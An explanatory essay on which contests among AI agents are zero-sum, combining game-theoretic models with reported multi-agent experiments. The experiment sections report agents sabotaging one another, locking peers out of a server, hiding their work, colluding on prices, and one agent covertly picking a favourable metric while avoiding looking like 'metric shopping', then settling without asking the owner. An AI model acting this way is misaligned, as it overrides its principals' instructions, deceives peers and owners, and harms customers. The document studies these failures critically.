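# Competition among large numbers of AI agents, and which of their contests are zero-sum

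## What makes a contest zero-sum?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an email assistant that can answer many messages as well as a human assistant could. Companies, governments and individuals deploy such agents, and the agents' goals can conflict. Two agents may bid for the same advertising slot or apply for the same grant, or one may try to break into a computer that another defends.

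People often call conflicts zero-sum, meaning that one side can gain only what the other loses. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, and it applies to fewer situations than everyday use suggests. The distinction matters because two parties in a truly zero-sum contest have nothing to negotiate about, while in almost any other contest they could both avoid some of the damage.

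### The basic terms

In a contest, several parties spend resources (computing power, money, time) to win a prize that not all of them can have. The resources they spend are their effort. When two people apply for one job, the job is the prize, and the evenings they spend writing applications are the effort. Spillovers are the gains or losses a contest brings to people who take no part in it. If two bars compete by turning up the music, the neighbours' lost sleep is a spillover.

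Some prizes are positional goods, whose value lies in having more of them than others do. A pupil's rank in class is one example. If every pupil's marks go up by ten points, nobody's rank changes, although the pupils may well have learned something.

A contest is zero-sum when the contestants' gains and losses add up to the same total whatever the outcome. Chess and Go are the usual examples, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) uses both. The total doesn't have to be zero. A chess tournament awards one point per game, which goes to the winner or is split equally in a draw.

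The terms positive-sum and negative-sum involve a different comparison, between having the contest and not having it. A positive-sum contest leaves the stated parties better off in total, and a negative-sum contest leaves them worse off in total. Poker can be any of the three. Among friends, the money only changes hands, so the game is zero-sum in money. In a casino that keeps a share of every pot, the players as a group lose money, so the game is negative-sum for them in money. It is positive-sum for them if their enjoyment is also counted and is worth more to them than the casino's share. Wikipedia's *Zero sum* makes the same point about casino poker, which stops being zero-sum once one counts the pleasure of gambling or the cost of running the house.

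A mixed-motive situation is one in which the parties' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of football teammates who all want to win but who each also earn a bonus for every goal they score. A striker may then shoot when a pass would serve the team better. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive. The report calls an outcome of such a situation a "conflict" if the parties could have reached another outcome that was better for at least one of them and worse for none. This definition covers an exhausted fishery as well as a lawsuit or a war.

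### Splitting a game into shared and opposed parts

One can calculate how much of a two-party situation is rivalry. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) does this by splitting the payoffs, the sums of money that each outcome is worth to each party, into a shared part and an opposed part. If the payoffs are a and b, the shared part is half their sum, (a + b)/2, which both parties receive. The opposed part is half their difference, (a − b)/2, which one party receives at the other's expense. Adding the opposed part to the shared part gives a, and subtracting it gives b. The split is unique, as *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) also notes, because these two equations determine the two parts.

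Suppose two delivery firms, North and South, each have an AI agent that books time at the same loading bay. Each agent can insist on the best slot or give way.

| What the agents do | Payoffs (North, South) | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| North insists, South gives way | (6, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| South insists, North gives way | (2, 6) | 4 | −2 |
| Both give way and take turns | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
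| Both insist and the bay jams | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The opposed part runs from −2 to 2 and the shared part from 1 to 5. The firms are rivals because, if North's agent could be sure that South's would give way, it would get 6 by insisting instead of 5 by taking turns. But they also share a strong interest in avoiding a jam, which would leave each of them 4 worse off than taking turns.

The opposed part is 0 in both of the last two rows, so an agent whose only goal was to stay ahead of its rival would have no reason to prefer taking turns over a jam. It would insist every time, because insisting improves its position relative to the other agent, whatever the other does. Two agents that treated this mixed-motive contest as zero-sum in this way would jam the bay every morning and earn 2 between them, when they could have earned 10.

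In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors in a beach town choose each day between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. If the $3 vendor had the beach alone and the $1 vendor took the airport, they would earn $600 and $80, a total of $680 instead of $400. The $1 vendor would refuse this arrangement unless the other paid for it.

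The split determines the payment. The shared part is worth at most $340 to each vendor. The opposed part, played as a separate zero-sum game in which each vendor tries only to outdo the other, is worth $100 to the $3 vendor. The settlement therefore gives the $3 vendor $340 + $100 = $440 and the other vendor $340 − $100 = $240. To reach it, the $3 vendor works the beach and hands over $160 of the $600 made there. In a longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) interpret the $100 as a measure of relative strength, meaning how far one party could outplay the other if they competed.

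The method works only if the parties can make binding agreements and pay each other, and if their payoffs are in money or something that works like it. If North counted in dollars and South in hours of sleep, the sum of their payoffs would be meaningless. A weaker test still works in that case. If both parties rank some pair of outcomes in the same order, as North and South both rank taking turns above a jam, the contest is not one of pure opposition.

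Pure opposition is rare by that test. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of the 144 simplest games, in which two players have two options each and rank the outcomes. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, drew 1,000 two-player games with random payoffs and found few in which the players' combined payoff was close to constant. These counts are limited evidence about real contests, because nobody draws those at random, and the organiser of an auction or an election sets up a single prize on purpose. But the counts do show that a zero-sum contest needs a very particular arrangement of payoffs, so anyone who claims to have found one should be able to point to that arrangement.

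### Who counts as a party

Whether a contest is zero-sum depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Suppose two bakeries sell 1,000 loaves a week between them at $3 a loaf, and a price war brings the price down to $2. If the same customers buy the same amount of bread, the bakeries lose $1,000 a week and the customers gain $1,000, so the price war is negative-sum for the bakeries alone but zero-sum for bakeries and customers together. If a loaf costs $1 to bake and the lower price also attracts new customers, the bakeries make some profit on the extra loaves and the new customers get bread they value at more than they pay. The price war is then positive-sum for everyone together. An agreement between the bakeries to return to $3 would undo these effects, which is the usual objection to price collusion.

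John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, showed that any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a fictitious player who makes no moves and whose payoff is always the negative of the other players' total. ProofWiki's *Non-Zero-Sum Game as Zero-Sum Game* states the general version, that a game for n players can always become a zero-sum game for n + 1. At the loading bay, the fictitious player would lose 8 when one agent insists and the other gives way, 10 when they take turns, and 2 when the bay jams. Every row would then add up to zero, but North and South would have the same reasons to take turns as before.

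Adding a fictitious player let mathematicians treat all games by one method. But calling a real contest "zero-sum" is meaningful only if the parties are listed and all of them exist. The fictitious player doesn't exist, so nobody bears its losses. The bakeries' customers do, so their $1,000 is a spillover from the price war.

### Three or more parties

Even when the real parties are listed correctly, "zero-sum" means less if there are more than two of them. Suppose that three agents, A, B and C, divide 100 units of computing time by majority vote. The contest is zero-sum because the total is 100 however they vote. But A and B can ally, take 50 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer B 60 and keep 40, which is better for both of them, and A can respond with an offer to C. The bargaining can continue indefinitely because no division is stable, including an equal split. At least one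 agent always holds something, so the other two hold less than 100 between them and can use their majority to take all 100.

Dafoe and colleagues conclude that pure conflict occurs almost entirely in two-player contests. With three players, if B always loses when A gains, and C always gains when B loses, then A and C gain together. A zero-sum contest among three parties therefore offers many opportunities for two of them to cooperate, always at the third's expense.

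Hughes and colleagues tested whether agents that learn by trial and error would find such alliances. In one of their games, three players each choose between two actions. If one player's choice differs from the other two's, that player gets nothing and the others get half the prize each. If all three match, each gets a third. When one player always repeated the same action, the other two would have done best to choose the opposite action together. But from almost any starting point they learned to copy the first player and got a third each, because an agent that switched alone got nothing. In 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player zero-sum games, one player could trap the other two in this way by keeping to a fixed policy. However, the games were tiny, and the agents had no way to make promises. When Hughes and colleagues let agents sign contracts with each other in a simple model of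 economic competition, the agents did better.

### Fixed resources and fixed benefit

The number of units of computing time is fixed at 100, but the total benefit usually depends on how they are divided, because returns diminish as an agent puts its first units to the most valuable uses and later units to less valuable ones. Suppose an agent's benefit is the square root of the units it holds. If one of two agents takes all 100, the total benefit is 10. If each takes 50, each gets a benefit of about 7.1, for a total of about 14.1. If they fought for all 100 units with even odds, each would get an average benefit of 5, so both do better by sharing, even before subtracting the resources used in fighting.

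Differences in what the parties need have the same effect. An agent that works at night can share a machine with one that works by day, and in Wikipedia's example, a country with too many bananas can trade with one that has too many apples.

There are exceptions, and they may matter more for AI agents than for people. An agent whose goal is to produce as much of something as possible may gain as much from the hundredth unit of computing time as from the first. If its rival does too, every division of the time gives the same total benefit, and an agreement saves them only the effort of competing. If the prize is a positional good, one party can rise only when another falls. Some prizes also lose their value when divided. Half the computing time a job needs may be worth nothing, though the parties could still take turns, or one could pay the other not to compete.

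### Three questions for any contest

Classifying a contest requires knowing whether the prize is fixed in benefit as well as quantity, whether the effort creates value or uses up resources the contestants could have kept, and who else gains or loses.

Two ticket resellers might each send an AI agent to buy up the 500 seats for a concert at the listed price. The number of seats is fixed, and the agents compete by trying to reload a web page faster than each other, which produces nothing. Fans end up paying more, and the ticket site has to pay for the extra traffic. Two engineering firms whose agents draw up rival designs for a town's new footbridge also compete for a fixed prize, the commission, and the loser's work may go to waste. But their effort goes into the designs, and the town gets to choose the better one. In both contests, the rivals could save themselves the expense of competing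 by drawing lots. Fans would be no worse off if the resellers did this, but the town could end up with the worse bridge if the engineering firms did.

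## Would AI agents compete with one another?

AI agents already compete when people give them conflicting instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests of the company's Claude models in which copies of the same model sabotaged each other's work, although copies of one newer model almost always reached a truce eventually. Large populations of agents could also compete for reasons unrelated to their instructions, but there is less evidence about those reasons.

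### Where competition comes from

Agents act for principals, meaning the people or organisations that deploy them. If two builders want the same plot of land, their agents will bid against each other because each is doing its job. Making the agents more obedient wouldn't prevent this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that agents that faithfully serve their principals can still end up in conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

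Selection pressure, the tendency of some kinds of agent to spread more than others, can make agents more competitive even if nobody asks for it. Suppose a firm runs 50 cautious sales agents and 50 pushy ones. Each month, without checking their sales methods, it copies the agents that sold the most and retires the ones that sold the least. If this raises the ratio of pushy to cautious agents by 10% a month, about 91 of the 100 agents will be pushy after two years.

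Agents could also have conflicting goals that no principal gave them. Developers train an agent by rewarding certain results, and the agent may learn to pursue something slightly different from what the developers intended. An agent trained to obtain computing time for its projects might keep collecting it after the projects are finished. Two such agents would compete for computing time even if their principals were working together.

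Each source of competition needs a different remedy. Developers could retrain an agent that hoards computing time, but retraining would not resolve the conflict between the two builders, who would both still want the land. The sales firm would have to change how it decides which agents to keep.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents can also do damage without competing, or by failing to compete when they should. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, divides failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

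Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways. The report demonstrates it with two versions of GPT-3.5, an older language model, steering simulated cars. One version was trained to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Both were trying to let an ambulance through, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while versions without this training failed in 2 of 40. More capable agents should make fewer of these mistakes, because agents with the same goal have no reason to mislead each other and can announce what they are about to do.

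Agents with partly different goals can miss a better outcome that was open to them, and greater capability may not reduce this kind of conflict. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user choose later. If every assistant did this, the restaurants would appear full while many tables stood empty. Anthropic saw something similar when it asked agents to get jobs accepted by a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with requests, checking up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

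Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, usually in secret and at someone else's expense. In a pricing game, Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. The agents avoided a price war, but customers would have paid higher prices as a result.

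The foundation's scheme has no category for agents that fail to cooperate in a zero-sum contest, because cooperating would bring them no joint gain. Calling a contest a conflict in this sense therefore implies that the contestants could have done better by cooperating.

### The case for fierce competition

Alexander (2014) argues in *Meditations on Moloch* that intense competition can destroy everything the competitors value except winning. He imagines rats arriving on an island with so much food that they have time to make art. They multiply until the island can feed no more. Some rats then give up art to spend more time looking for food, and fewer of their young starve. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any group that takes it up again dies out. The rats are no better fed than before, because the population has grown to match the food supply.

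Alexander calls situations like this multipolar traps. In each, a competitor can gain an edge by sacrificing something it values, and its rivals must then make the same sacrifice or lose. Once they all have, nobody has an edge and everyone is worse off, but no single competitor can escape by behaving better.

He names four things that prevent such traps. Resources may be plentiful, as they were when the first rats arrived. Physical limits can make some sacrifices useless. For example, an employer gains nothing by denying workers sleep if they then get less done. Some competitions reward serving people, as when a coffee grower has to please customers and attract workers. Finally, competitors can coordinate, for example through laws that bind all of them.

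Software weakens several of these protections. Raising a child takes many years, but anyone with spare hardware can copy an agent at once, so a population of agents could use up a surplus very quickly. Agents also don't need sleep. A coffee grower that replaces its workers with machines no longer has to attract workers with decent conditions. That leaves coordination as the main protection, and Alexander doubts that it happens easily.

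A more extreme argument concerns agents with a single, unlimited goal. An agent that wants to turn all available matter into paperclips and one that wants to turn it all into pencils can't both succeed, so each is a threat to the other. A new version of the paperclip agent may also be a threat, because if the old version wants blue paperclips and the new one wants red, the old version gets nothing from the new one's success. On this view, every new agent is an enemy of all the others, and the fighting ends only when one agent remains.

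Two agents with incompatible goals can still do better by splitting resources than by fighting to the finish. Suppose each has an even chance of winning all of 100 units of matter, and fighting would destroy 20 of them. Each would get 40 units on average by fighting, but 50 by splitting the matter equally and peacefully. Fighting to the finish makes sense only with a further assumption, such as that neither agent can trust the other to keep to the split, which is known as a commitment problem. The constant arrival of new agents makes this problem worse, because they aren't bound by deals that earlier agents made.

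### How variety and cooperation could survive

Natural selection has not produced a single organism that outcompetes all others, even where competition is severe. Plankton compete for light and nutrients in water that offers few separate habitats, yet many species live side by side. One reason is that energy used for one ability is not available for another, so organisms specialise. Another is that each new species creates opportunities for others, such as those that feed on it.

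One type's success can also limit its further spread, because the more common it becomes, the more other types gain by learning to exploit or resist it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it could also happen among AI agents. If most purchasing agents haggle in the same way, a sales agent that exploits their method makes money, and purchasing agents that haggle differently then do better.

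This is a good reason to expect variety, but a population can contain thousands of kinds of agent without any that are useful to people, just as a varied ecosystem can be full of parasites. An answer to Alexander also has to show that at least some of the decent behaviour benefits the agents that engage in it.

Competition can favour agents that cooperate. A group whose members help each other can beat individuals who fight alone, and it will last longer if its members punish those who take without giving. Friendship, anger at cheats and a sense of fairness plausibly evolved among humans because they supported this kind of cooperation. This is a better reply to Alexander than the one in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*. That paper objects that he seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and that the outlook would improve even if agents were 95% selfish. But selection would tend to remove the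 other 5% if it put agents at a disadvantage.

Cooperation is beneficial only under certain conditions, which may not hold among AI agents. One condition is that power is spread fairly evenly, though not necessarily equally. If the strongest agent has 30 units of computing power and four others have 20 each, the four can restrain it together but not alone. They can no longer do so if one agent becomes stronger than all the others combined.

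The parties also need something to gain from each other. People want many different things at different times, so they usually find something to trade. An agent that cares only about paperclips has fewer uses for what a pencil-making agent can offer. Single-minded agents could still gain by trading resources or avoiding a fight, but they would have fewer ways to benefit each other.

To be deterred, cheats must expect to meet their victims again, or at least to get a bad reputation. Agents may fail to use records of past behavior even when computers store them perfectly. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes the AI Village, a project in which 27 agents work eight hours a day on goals such as running online shops. After 40 actions, an agent must summarize its work in a memory file, and it starts its next session from that summary.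 The agents write histories and lists of lessons learned, then fail to consult them and learn the same lessons again. A reputation system would need to show agents each other's records when they decide whether to trust one another.

Agents must also be able to communicate and to recognise lies. They can exchange text far faster than people can, and developers might one day let them inspect each other's internal workings, but speed alone is not enough. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that the shared information favoured the wrong one. Groups running Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Mythos 5 also did best in a test where agents chose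 routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, its accuracy held at about 85%, while that of the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Agents might also become too good at calculating their own advantage to cooperate reliably. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every occasion on which stealing would benefit them. An agent that could work this out might cooperate nearly all the time but cheat whenever cheating was safe, so others could rely on it only as long as they could watch it.

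### Copies of one model with conflicting instructions

The clearest evidence of agents fighting comes from an Anthropic experiment based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Researchers asked three copies of the same model to rewrite a program that ran on a server all three could reach. Each copy was told to use a different new programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers repeated the experiment 120 times with each model, watching for four hours each time.

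All the models quickly treated the others' changes as deliberate interference. They stopped each other's programs, shut each other out of the server and disguised their own work so that the others would leave it alone. The sabotage grew more aggressive over time. Nobody had told them to attack each other, but they couldn't all carry out their instructions, and they had enough access to the server to do harm.

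Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens of runs with each model never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

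In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others were following different orders and meant no harm. They apologised in notes left with the code, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to decide. But the 98% figure does not measure how much the agents fought before making peace. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent first won by locking the others out and only later let them back in to negotiate. These models could also fight more effectively, and an owner who checked the server halfway through might have found two of the three agents shut out.

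The contest is not zero-sum. If each user scores 1 for getting their preferred language and 0 otherwise, the total is 1 whichever agent wins, but 0 if an endless fight leaves the program unusable. Even users who cared only about their own language would therefore have been better off drawing lots at the start, which would have given them a working program and each a one-in-three chance of getting their language.

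Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament in which each agent would write its own version of the program and the fastest would win. In one case, the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for a measure that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It reminded itself in its written reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the codebase.

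A speed contest is far less wasteful than sabotage, and its result could be useful to the program's owner. But the agents did not ask the owner, who might have cared more about how easily the staff could maintain the code. The two losing agents also abandoned their users' instructions under an agreement that those users had never seen. Agents may therefore reach a settlement that suits them but serves the people they work for poorly.

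### Debates framed as a fight for survival

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told agents that they were in conflict, whereas the agents in Anthropic's experiment discovered it for themselves. Four models from different companies (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discussed a question over several rounds, and each saw everything the others had proposed. In the competitive version, the researchers told them the discussion was a zero-sum game with a single winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. They also told the agents that completing the task came first.

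The questions were of three kinds: difficult searches with one correct answer, open research questions, and social topics that called for a short persuasive essay. Another language model scored the answers for competitive behaviour, which covered boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on other agents and flattery. In some debates the researchers added a fair judge, an extra agent that commented on the quality of each proposal after every round.

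| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat of removal, fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Searches: competitive behaviour | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research questions: factual accuracy | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research questions: competitive behaviour | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
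| Persuasive essays: competitive behaviour | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat made the agents more competitive on every task, and their answers got worse. Both effects were much larger on the two tasks without a single correct answer, where an agent might win by sounding impressive. The agents also went off topic in 81% of cases in the essay debates, up from 15%, but they stayed on topic slightly better than before in the debates on research questions.

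The fair judge reduced competitive behaviour throughout, but halved accuracy on the searches. Ma and colleagues suggest that its comments made the agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that such searches need. When the agents instead voted on which proposal was worst, they also became less competitive overall, but as the rounds went on, more of them criticised rivals to protect themselves.

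These debates were not naturally zero-sum, since a good answer helps whoever asked the question. The researchers made the agents' rewards zero-sum by describing them that way, and the agents behaved accordingly. But the prompt introduced a single winner, the word "zero-sum" and the threat of removal together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. An employer who offered a bonus for the best proposal, without threatening the other agents, might see a much smaller effect. The models also date from 2025, and Anthropic's later results suggest that behaviour in conflicts can vary greatly between models.

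### From a few agents to many

Adding agents doesn't necessarily make them behave more competitively. When Ma and colleagues raised the number of debaters from four to ten, the average score for competitive behaviour fell on all three tasks. On the essays, for example, it fell from 1.18 to 0.92. However, the six added models included several of the milder ones, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, so the drop may be due mostly to which models joined rather than how many.

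Agents in larger groups can have trouble working together even when they have nothing to compete for. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In larger teams, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the finished code, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided clashes largely by staying out of their teammates' files. Only Sonnet 5 did a lot of work on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted.

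Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate working copies of the code the same name. Such similarity could help agents cooperate. As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* explains, some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy should cooperate because the copy will probably reach the same decision. But Anthropic observed the opposite in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Agents from different developers, with different histories, would probably vary more. A real population might therefore avoid these sudden mass betrayals, but it might also find it harder to reach the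 kind of truce that three copies of Mythos 5 reached.

Tests in which researchers assign the agents' goals are best suited to studying rivalry between principals, because they recreate it directly. They can't be used to find out whether agents would develop conflicting goals of their own. They are also too short to detect selection pressure, which works by changing which agents remain in use. At the sales firm, the ratio of pushy to cautious agents rose by 10% a month, so it would have changed by about 0.05% during a four-hour test.

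## How can competition among many agents be modelled?

Anthropic's largest teams had 80 agents and worked for 12 hours. To estimate what thousands of agents would do over months, researchers need models that reduce a contest to a few quantities, such as the value of the prize and the cost of effort. Economists and biologists developed the simplest of these models for people and animals, so their predictions hold for AI agents only as far as the agents fit the assumptions.

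### The Tullock contest

In a raffle, a player who holds 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30% chance of winning, and the losers don't get their money back. Economists call a contest like this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who analysed it in 1980. In *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026) mention advertising and military conflict as applications of such models. For AI agents, the tickets could be job applications, messages to a customer or requests to a server.

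Suppose the prize is worth V, one agent spends x, and its rivals together spend Y. The agent's expected profit, meaning its average profit over many such contests, is V × x/(x + Y) − x. One more dollar raises its chance of winning by about Y/(x + Y)², so the agent gains by spending more until V × Y/(x + Y)² falls to 1. If n agents are in the same position, they all stop at the same x, so Y is (n − 1)x, the total is nx, and the stopping condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each agent therefore spends (n − 1)V/n², and together they spend (n − 1)V/n. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own choice.

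For a prize of $1,000, the formulas give these amounts:

| Number of agents | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 | $500 | $250 |
| 5 | $160 | $800 | $40 |
| 10 | $90 | $900 | $10 |
| 100 | $9.90 | $990 | $0.10 |

Rent dissipation is economists' term for the share of the prize that the contestants spend competing for it. It is 50% with two equal contestants and 90% with ten. Although the prize is fixed, the contest is not zero-sum for the contestants, because their combined profit depends on how much they spend. If ten agents drew lots instead, each agent's expected profit would be $100 rather than $10.

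The formulas give the total that players spend, but not where the money goes. The organiser of a raffle keeps the ticket money, so the players' loss is the organiser's gain. If agents spend the money on reloading a web page, they use up electricity and computing time for nothing. If they spend it on designs for a footbridge, the town may get a better bridge. The model gives the same total in all three cases, so it can't show whether a contest is good or bad for everyone together.

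Making effort cheaper doesn't reduce total spending. If the price of a raffle ticket falls from $1 to 10 cents, each of the ten agents buys 900 tickets instead of 90, still spends $90, and still has a one-in-ten chance. In general, if a unit of effort costs c, each agent buys (n − 1)V/(n²c) units, so it spends (n − 1)V/n² whatever the value of c. The extra units may still affect outsiders. If the tickets are job applications, for example, the employer has 9,000 to read instead of 900.

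Lower setup costs can also increase the number of contestants. An agent's owner gains from entering only if the expected profit, V/n², covers the setup cost. If setup costs $10, the $1,000 prize attracts ten agents, which spend $900 on effort and $100 on setup. If setup costs 10 cents, a hundred agents enter and spend $990 on effort and $10 on setup. In both cases, total spending equals the $1,000 prize.

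All this assumes that each unit of effort costs as much as the last. The cost per unit could rise if agents needed scarce computing time and had to turn to more expensive suppliers. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a different contest, in which the cost of effort rises with its square. Doubling the prize quadruples spending in that contest but only doubles it in the Tullock contest.

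### Unequal contestants

Díaz-García and colleagues also give the equilibrium for contestants with different costs. Suppose one of two agents competing for the $1,000 prize pays $1 per ticket and the other pays 25 cents. The first buys 160 tickets and the second buys 640, so the second wins 80% of the time. Each spends $160, for a total of $320, or 0.32V, compared with 0.50V when their costs were equal.

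The weaker agent spends less because it has little chance of winning, so the stronger one doesn't have to spend much to stay ahead. Their combined profit rises from $500 to $680, but it is split much more unequally, with $640 going to the stronger agent.

The effect is at least as large with many agents. If one of ten agents has costs a quarter as high as the others', it wins about 76% of the time, and total spending falls from $900 to about $420. With three or more agents, some may not compete. If two agents pay $1 per ticket and a third would pay $2, the first two buy 250 tickets each. The third agent's first ticket would then give it about one chance in 500 of winning $1,000. That chance is worth about $2, which only just covers the price, so the third agent stays out. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) notes that at least two contestants always remain.

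A population of a million agents might therefore contain only a few serious contestants for any one prize, depending on how much the agents differ. Copies of one model that run on similar rented hardware have almost the same costs, and nearly equal contestants are the ones whose combined spending approaches the value of the prize.

### When the biggest spender always wins

An agent that buys twice as many raffle tickets as its only rival still loses a third of the time. In many contests, outspending a rival gives a larger advantage. *Agentic Markets* (2025) describes a general form of the Tullock contest in which each agent's spending is raised to a power r, and its share of the resulting total is its chance of winning. With r = 1 this is the ordinary Tullock contest, which works like the raffle. With r = 2, an agent that spends twice as much as its only rival wins 80% of the time. Two equal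 agents competing for a prize worth V each spend rV/4, so when r = 2 their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

In the extreme case, called an all-pay auction, the highest bid always wins and every bidder pays. Two agents racing to buy the last concert ticket are in a similar contest, because the faster agent gets the ticket but the slower agent's owner has still paid for a fast connection.

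No pair of fixed bids is stable in an all-pay auction for $1,000. If one agent always bid $300, the other could win by bidding $301, and the first would then do better to bid $302 or nothing. In equilibrium, two equal agents each choose a bid at random between $0 and $1,000. A bid of $300 wins 30% of the time, which is worth $300 on average, so it breaks even, as does every other bid. The average bid is $500, so the two agents together spend $1,000 on average, which *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) calls full rent dissipation. Their bids add up to more than the prize is worth half the time.

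This result requires agents that can afford to bid up to the full value of the prize and that know they are equals. As in the Tullock contest, total spending falls if one agent has lower costs.

### Contests of many rounds

A company rarely wins a market through one effort. In a long series of rounds, the contestants pay again in every round. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, found that whether their total spending uses up the whole prize depends on how long an early win continues to matter.

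Suppose two agents play the best of three rounds for $1,000, and each round is a Tullock contest. If each wins one of the first two rounds, the third is a single contest for the $1,000, and each expects a profit of $250 from it. The winner of the first round therefore has $750 at stake in the second, because it gets $1,000 if it wins and a third round worth $250 if it loses. The loser of the first round has only $250 at stake, so it spends a third as much as the leader and wins the second round one time in four. Overall, the winner of the first round takes the prize seven times out of eight. The two agents spend $641 on average, which is more than the $500 they would spend on a single round but well below the value of the prize.

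Economists call this the discouragement effect. Deng and colleagues proved that it persists however long the series is, so even a best-of-1,001 contest leaves the contestants a fixed share of the prize. The same is true of a tug-of-war, which a contestant wins by getting a certain number of rounds ahead. A leader can build such an advantage that the laggard effectively gives up, even if the end is many rounds away.

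The result is different if one defeat can wipe out a lead. When a contestant must win a certain number of rounds in a row to take the prize, total spending approaches the prize's full value as that number grows. The same happens in a long tug-of-war that sometimes returns to the start at random. In a third example, outside events keep reopening the contest between an incumbent and a challenger. The incumbent has a large advantage each time, but over enough rounds it will almost certainly lose its position. Deng and colleagues showed that contestants spend nearly the full value of the prize if and only if each is almost certain to find itself, at some stage, in a position worth almost nothing.

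Deng and colleagues compare the incumbent's position to Kodak's lead in film photography, which lost much of its value when digital cameras arrived. Competition among AI agents may be similar if each new generation of models cancels the advantages users built up with the previous one. But if the winner of an early round gains data or customers that it can keep, its rivals may give up sooner and waste less. The proofs cover only two contestants, though Deng and colleagues conjecture that the results extend to more.

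### Effort that raises a shared risk

Contestants in these models lose, on average, no more than the prize is worth, but they can lose far more if their effort also endangers something they all depend on.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that develop a dangerous technology. Both advance at the same speed until they decide to stop, and a company that stops can't start again. Each company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. The more advanced company's technology also creates a risk of disaster, which would end both companies' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they continue to profit from what they have built.

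A company wants to keep advancing as long as a little more progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster over the same period. Part of that rise comes from taking market share from its rival. But if both companies advance together, neither gains share, and both still take the risk. Fudenberg and Koh show that the race can continue up to the point where a company would stop if it wrongly believed its rival was about to stand still.

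One of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples shows how much rivalry can add to the danger. If each company always had half of the market, the race would end after about 1.0 units of time, by which point the probability of disaster would be 22%. If market share depends on who is ahead, the race lasts between 1.9 and 3.5 units, and the probability is between 44% and 78%. In one of the equilibria, both companies continue to the upper limit.

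The upper limit exists only because each company sees at once when the other stops. A company that stops at that point therefore knows that its rival will stop too. The argument extends to any number of companies. If news of a stop travels slowly, the company that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, and both may keep racing until there is a disaster.

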